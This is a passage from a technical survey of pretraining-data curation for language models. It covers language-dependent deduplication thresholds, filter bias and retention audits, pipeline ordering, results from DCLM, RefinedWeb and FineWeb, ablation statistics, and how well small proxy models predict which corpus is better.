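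A deduplication threshold set in tokens covers fewer words in some languages than in others. In *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026) found that an existing NVIDIA tokenizer used 2.05 tokens per word for Hindi and 4.97 for Malayalam. A rule that removes repeated passages of 50 tokens would therefore apply to passages of about 24 words in Hindi but only 10 in Malayalam, short enough to catch ordinary set phrases. Adding 32,000 entries to the vocabulary cut the Malayalam figure to 2.77 tokens per word, so 50 tokens would cover about 18 words.

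Trained scorers can also work poorly in other languages, as QuRating's bias towards English shows. Recent pipelines therefore rebuild the filters for each language, as Gold and colleagues did with their rules and classifier for German. For Portuguese, Corrêa and colleagues used language-model judges with separate prompts for educational value and toxicity, and trained annotators for both. Separate scores let a builder remove toxic pages without also requiring higher educational value. MuRating instead transfers English judgements through translation, which takes less work but may carry over English ideas of good writing.

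### Reducing the imbalance

The clearest evidence is for sampling by score instead of applying a cut-off. In QuRating's audit, this narrowed the gap between postdoctoral fellows and "mommas" from 66% versus 1% to 22% versus 6%. It also did not lower average accuracy when the team selected text for educational value.

A builder could go further and set a separate threshold for each language or topic. CCNet already sets its cut-offs by language, and keeping the best 10% of pages within each topic would likewise give every topic the same retention rate. In Lucy and colleagues' regressions, topic generally affected scores more than location or type of owner did, so this should also remove much of the difference between occupations. It wouldn't help the Asian pages that language detectors reject, because the gap in rejection rates remained within topics. Removing boilerplate first or checking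 the language of each paragraph seems more promising for those pages. Equal retention rates also have a drawback, since they keep the best tenth of a topic even if most of its pages are spam.

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* recommends against using word lists at all to filter obscenity. A classifier can take context into account, but it may also be biased. Gururangan and colleagues cite research in which Perspective API's scores matched the views of annotators who tend to see African American English as more toxic.

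Builders can check any of these choices with a retention audit:

1. Run the filter on pages with known topics, regions or dialects, such as the AboutMe websites.
2. Divide each group's retention rate by the overall rate, and set aside groups too small to measure.
3. Read samples of removed pages from the groups with the lowest ratios. If most are spam or product lists, the low rate may be justified.
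4. Run a small ablation of the filter, and compare the models' loss on good held-out text from those groups.

The last step would connect the two kinds of evidence, and none of the audits above includes it.

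## Testing a complete pipeline

A step that helps on its own may add little to a full pipeline, because an earlier step may already have removed the same pages. Builders therefore have to choose the order of the steps and test them both separately and together.

### The order of the steps

It usually makes sense to run the cheapest operations first, so that the expensive ones have less text to process:

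1. Block unwanted web addresses and extract the text. Checking an address takes almost no compute, and every later step depends on the extracted text.
2. Identify the language, because the rules in the next step differ between languages.
3. Apply hand-written rules, which look at one page at a time.
4. Remove exact copies, using one hash per page.
5. Remove near-duplicates with MinHash or a similar method, which needs many hashes per page.
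6. Remove semantic duplicates. This takes a neural embedding of every page, and big groups of ordinary copies would make the clusters slow to search.
7. Score the remaining pages for quality and choose a cut-off.
8. Set the mixture, because the size of each domain depends on all the steps before it.

The first step, extracting text from web pages, affects how well the trained model performs. Li and colleagues, who built DCLM, extracted text in three ways, applied the same rules to each version and trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on the results. The model trained on Common Crawl's ready-made WET text had a CORE score of 20.7. Models trained on the main text extracted from raw HTML by resiliparse and trafilatura scored 24.1 and 24.5. They chose resiliparse because it runs eight times as fast as trafilatura.

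The order of deduplication and quality filtering can change the result. Suppose a pool of ten pages contains five copies of one good page and five different, weaker pages. Keeping the best half and then removing duplicates leaves one page. Removing duplicates first leaves six pages, and keeping the best half of those leaves three. A fixed score threshold avoids this problem for exact copies, since they all get the same score.

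The CuraWeb team used a different order. It removed exact copies first, which cut 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion, then assigned topic and quality labels to the pages that passed an address blocklist. It needed the labels early because it exempts pages about mathematics, science and code from its hand-written rules. The drawback is that the team's model scored many near-duplicates that MinHash later removed. *MobileLLM-R2* describes a shorter pipeline that starts from datasets other teams have already filtered and adds no new quality classifier.

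Experimental evidence also supports setting the mixture last. Li and colleagues replaced a third of several web datasets with Wikipedia, books, code and similar sources. This raised the CORE score by 2.2 points for C4 and 1.4 for RefinedWeb, but lowered it by 1.2 for DCLM-Baseline. Sources that improve a loosely filtered corpus can therefore make a well-filtered one worse, at least on CORE, which mostly tests language and general knowledge.

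### From 240 trillion tokens to 3.8 trillion

DCLM's pool holds the text of 200 billion Common Crawl documents from before 2023. The table shows how many of its tokens remain at each stage of the pipeline. The first and last rows are Li and colleagues' figures, and the two in the middle are rough estimates.

| Stage | Tokens left | Share of the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Extracted text | 240 trillion | 100% |
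| After the language filter and rules | about 31 trillion | 13% |
| After deduplication | about 19 trillion | 8% |
| After the quality classifier | 3.8 trillion | 1.6% |

The 13% comes from Mohri and colleagues, who ran DCLM's code on their sample of 670 million tokens. Li and colleagues deduplicated the text in 100 separate parts, each of which would contain about 310 billion tokens. In their tests, the same method removed 35% of a 227-billion-token pool and 40% of a 341-billion-token one, so the estimate uses a removal rate of 39%.

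The classifier keeps 10% of documents but, by these estimates, about 20% of tokens, partly because the documents it keeps are longer. They average about 1,200 tokens, compared with 836 in one of the deduplicated test pools. The rest of the gap is probably error in the estimates.

In Mohri and colleagues' sample, 2.1% of the tokens survived the whole pipeline, compared with 1.6% of the full pool. A small sample understates duplication because it rarely includes two copies of the same page. If a page has c copies in the pool and the sample takes a random share q of all pages, the chance that a sampled copy has a duplicate in the sample is

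1 − (1 − q)^(c − 1)

For a sample of 670 million tokens from a pool of 240 trillion, q is about 0.0000028. A sampled page with 100 copies in the pool has a 0.03% chance of having a duplicate in the sample, and a page with 100,000 copies has a 24% chance. If the sample were a tenth of the pool, the page with 100 copies would almost certainly have a duplicate in it. Li and colleagues' tests show the same trend, with the share of tokens removed rising from 29% for a pool of 114 billion tokens to 46% for one of 569 billion.

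Many duplicates remain in DCLM-Baseline because it was deduplicated in separate parts. When Li and colleagues ran MinHash over the whole dataset, it marked 85% of the documents for removal.

### RefinedWeb against curated sources

Penedo, Malartic and colleagues (2023), in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, tested whether a good model needs books, papers and other curated sources as well as web text, as many developers then believed. They built a corpus entirely from Common Crawl and blocked common curated sources such as Wikipedia and arXiv. Their pipeline used rules and two kinds of deduplication but no quality classifier. Of the original documents, 48% remained after language identification, 23% after the rules and roughly 11%, or about 5 trillion tokens, after deduplication.

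The models trained on each dataset had the same design and settings. Models with 1 billion parameters were trained on 27 billion tokens, and those with 3 billion parameters on 60 billion tokens. The scores are average accuracies on six tasks.

| Training data | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| The Pile (curated) | 53.4 | 57.9 |
| OSCAR-22.01 (web, not deduplicated) | 52.7 | 55.9 |
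| OSCAR-21.09 (web) | 55.0 | 59.1 |
| C4 (web) | 55.7 | 59.6 |
| RefinedWeb, before the rules | 52.7 | 57.4 |
| RefinedWeb, after the rules | 54.3 | 58.2 |
| RefinedWeb, after the rules and deduplication | 56.2 | 59.8 |

RefinedWeb beat the Pile by 2.8 and 1.9 points. Its lead over C4 was only 0.5 and 0.2 points, which could be noise. For the larger comparison, the team trained models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens each. These clearly beat other teams' models trained on the Pile and matched GPT-3 models that used similar compute. To check that the training setup didn't explain the lead over the Pile models, the team also trained its own 1-billion-parameter model on the Pile, and it performed about as well as another team's Pile model.

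A second experiment suggests that much of the Pile's disadvantage came from poor cleaning. The team applied its rules and deduplication to the Pile, separately and together:

| Dataset | Original | Rules only | Deduplication only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | 53.4 | 54.2 | 54.5 | 55.2 |
| C4 | 55.7 | 56.2 | 55.9 | 56.4 |
| OSCAR-21.09 | 55.0 | 55.4 | 55.6 | 55.5 |
| OSCAR-22.01 | 52.7 | 52.3 | 55.6 | 55.4 |

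Cleaning the Pile narrowed its gap with RefinedWeb from 2.8 points to 1.0. Deduplication helped all four datasets, while the filtering rules slightly hurt one of them. C4 gained little because it had already been deduplicated and filtered.

The result is good evidence that well-cleaned web text can replace curated sources for general English tasks. It provides little evidence about code or mathematics, which the six tasks don't cover. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023) reports that the team still used curated sources for its main models, with a final training mix of 84% web text and 16% curated sources.

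### FineWeb's rules, tested one at a time

The FineWeb team tested each part of their pipeline by training 1.7-billion-parameter models. For each version of the data, they trained two models with different random seeds, each on a different random sample. They trained on about 28 billion tokens to compare filtering rules and on 350 billion for larger decisions, such as whether to deduplicate across snapshots.

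They first tested C4's rules separately. The rule that lines must end in punctuation helped most, but it removed about 30% of the tokens. The other rules together did better than that one while removing far less text, so the team adopted them and looked for a punctuation rule that would remove less.

To find candidates, they compared more than 50 statistics between a dataset that had trained good models and one that had trained poor ones. They then tested the most promising cut-offs by training models. They kept three rules, which drop pages where

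- at most 12% of lines end in punctuation
- at least 10% of characters are in repeated lines
- at least 67% of lines are shorter than 30 characters.

Together these rules removed about 22% of the tokens and raised the average score by about 1%. Comparing good and bad datasets is a useful way to find rules that would be hard to guess. However, a team that tries many cut-offs on the same benchmarks will probably choose some that did well by luck, so a gain this small needs confirmation in a longer training run.

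### What makes an ablation convincing

Two training sets being compared should differ in only one way. One of DCLM's deduplication tests compared a setting that could delete paragraphs as short as 5 words with one that left paragraphs under 13 words alone. With 6.9-billion-parameter models trained on 276 billion tokens, the 5-word setting scored 32.5 on MMLU and the 13-word setting scored 44.3. But the 5-word setting also split its data into 32 parts and the 13-word setting into 10, so either change could have affected the scores. In a shorter test with 32 parts for both, the 13-word setting again scored higher, 28.7 to 26.3. Li and colleagues also note that deleting short paragraphs damages lists, such as the ingredients in a recipe.

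Both models should also train on the same number of tokens with the same settings, and the report should give the number of epochs for each. The choice of settings seems to have little effect on how datasets rank. Li and colleagues trained on C4, RedPajama and DCLM-Baseline with five combinations of learning rate and weight decay, and the three datasets ranked in the same order every time, though DCLM-Baseline's lead over RedPajama varied from 3.0 to 5.3 points.

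A single run per dataset is rarely enough to detect a small gain. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of s, the difference between two averages of n runs has a standard deviation of

s × √(2/n)

If scores have a standard deviation of s = 0.5 points between runs, the difference between two pipelines with one run each has a standard deviation of 0.71 points, so a gain needs to be about 1.4 points to exceed two standard deviations. With three runs each, about 0.8 points is enough. In DCLM's deduplication tests with 1.4-billion-parameter models, exact deduplication raised CORE by 1.3 points and MinHash raised it by 0.9, but using both raised it by only 0.3. Variation of about a point in these scores is a more likely explanation than the two methods cancelling each other out.

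Benchmark scores have to respond to changes in the pipeline at the model size tested. Most small models score no better than guessing on MMLU. Li and colleagues found that small models rise above chance sooner if the test compares the probabilities of whole answers instead of the letters A to D. But this method separated strong models less well. Three of them scored between 43% and 44% with it, and between 56% and 62% with the usual method. Averaging across benchmarks can also mislead when some categories contain more tests than others. The *MobileLLM-R2* team therefore averages its 20 benchmarks within six categories first, so that four knowledge tests don't count for twice as much as two mathematics tests.

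Builders should also remove benchmark questions from both training sets in the same way, since some filters favour leaked ones.

Finally, the gain should hold at a second scale. CuraWeb's lead over DCLM-Baseline was 1.8 points after 200 billion tokens and just under 2 points after a trillion. This suggests that the lead persists with longer training, but both tests used 3-billion-parameter models, so they don't show whether it holds for larger ones.

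*L20-Edu-135M* (Li, 2026) describes a 135-million-parameter model trained on one GPU with 13 billion tokens. For the last 3 billion, the project's filters kept about 3 million of 9.7 million candidate documents. Li lists what the filters removed but is careful not to credit any of them with improving the model, because the project trained no matching model without that filter. At the reported speeds, each such control would have taken at least a day on the same GPU. The paper also gives no error bars, since every result comes from a single run.

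### How often small runs pick the better corpus

*DataDecide* (2025) tests the assumption behind most ablations, that the better corpus for a small model is also better for a larger one. It compares models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to one billion parameters, trained on 25 corpora with three seeds each. It measures how often the better of two corpora at a small size was also the better one at one billion parameters.

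Ranking 25 corpora using models with 150 million parameters put about 80% of pairs in the right order. That is about 240 of the 300 pairs, compared with 150 expected from guessing. Eight methods that extrapolate from several model sizes did no better for the same compute than ranking the corpora at one size.

Even a much higher share of correct pairs doesn't guarantee a good choice. If the small models put the 13th-best corpus first and rank the others perfectly, only 12 of the 300 pairs are wrong. The accuracy is 96%, but the builder picks a mediocre corpus. *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (2026) reanalyses the DataDecide models and finds that this accuracy never guaranteed a choice within one point of the best. Model sizes that ranked more pairs correctly still tended to lead to better choices, with a Kendall's tau of 0.82. The paper also notes that the released 750-million-parameter models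 stop about 41% of the way through their training budget, so they aren't a fair test of that size.

DCLM's results suggest that larger proxy models better predict how curation methods will score at scale. Across ten methods, scores from 412-million-parameter proxies had a correlation of 0.84 with scores from 6.9-billion-parameter models. The correlation rose to 0.96 with 1.4-billion-parameter proxies and 0.98 with 2.8-billion-parameter proxies. As with mixtures, small runs are more reliable for discarding clearly worse corpora than for choosing among the best, so builders should compare the best ones at a larger size.

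### Signs of failure

| Sign | Likely causes | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity falls but accuracy stays flat | The held-out text resembles the selected text, or the benchmarks are too hard for the model | Loss on other text and on correct answers |
| Accuracy rises but perplexity on web text gets worse | The filter has narrowed the range of text | Tasks outside the target, and topic shares |
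| A gain vanishes at larger scale | The filtered text is repeating too often, or the small gain was noise | Epochs at each scale, and more seeds |
| One benchmark accounts for most of the gain | Leaked questions, or text in the benchmark's format | Retraining after decontamination |
| Two steps help separately but not together | Both remove the same pages, or the scores are noisy | Overlap in removed pages, and more seeds |
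| Training loss falls while held-out loss rises | The model is memorising repeated text | Copies per page and the weights of small domains |
| A topic or language nearly disappears | The rules or classifier don't suit that kind of text | Samples of the removed pages |
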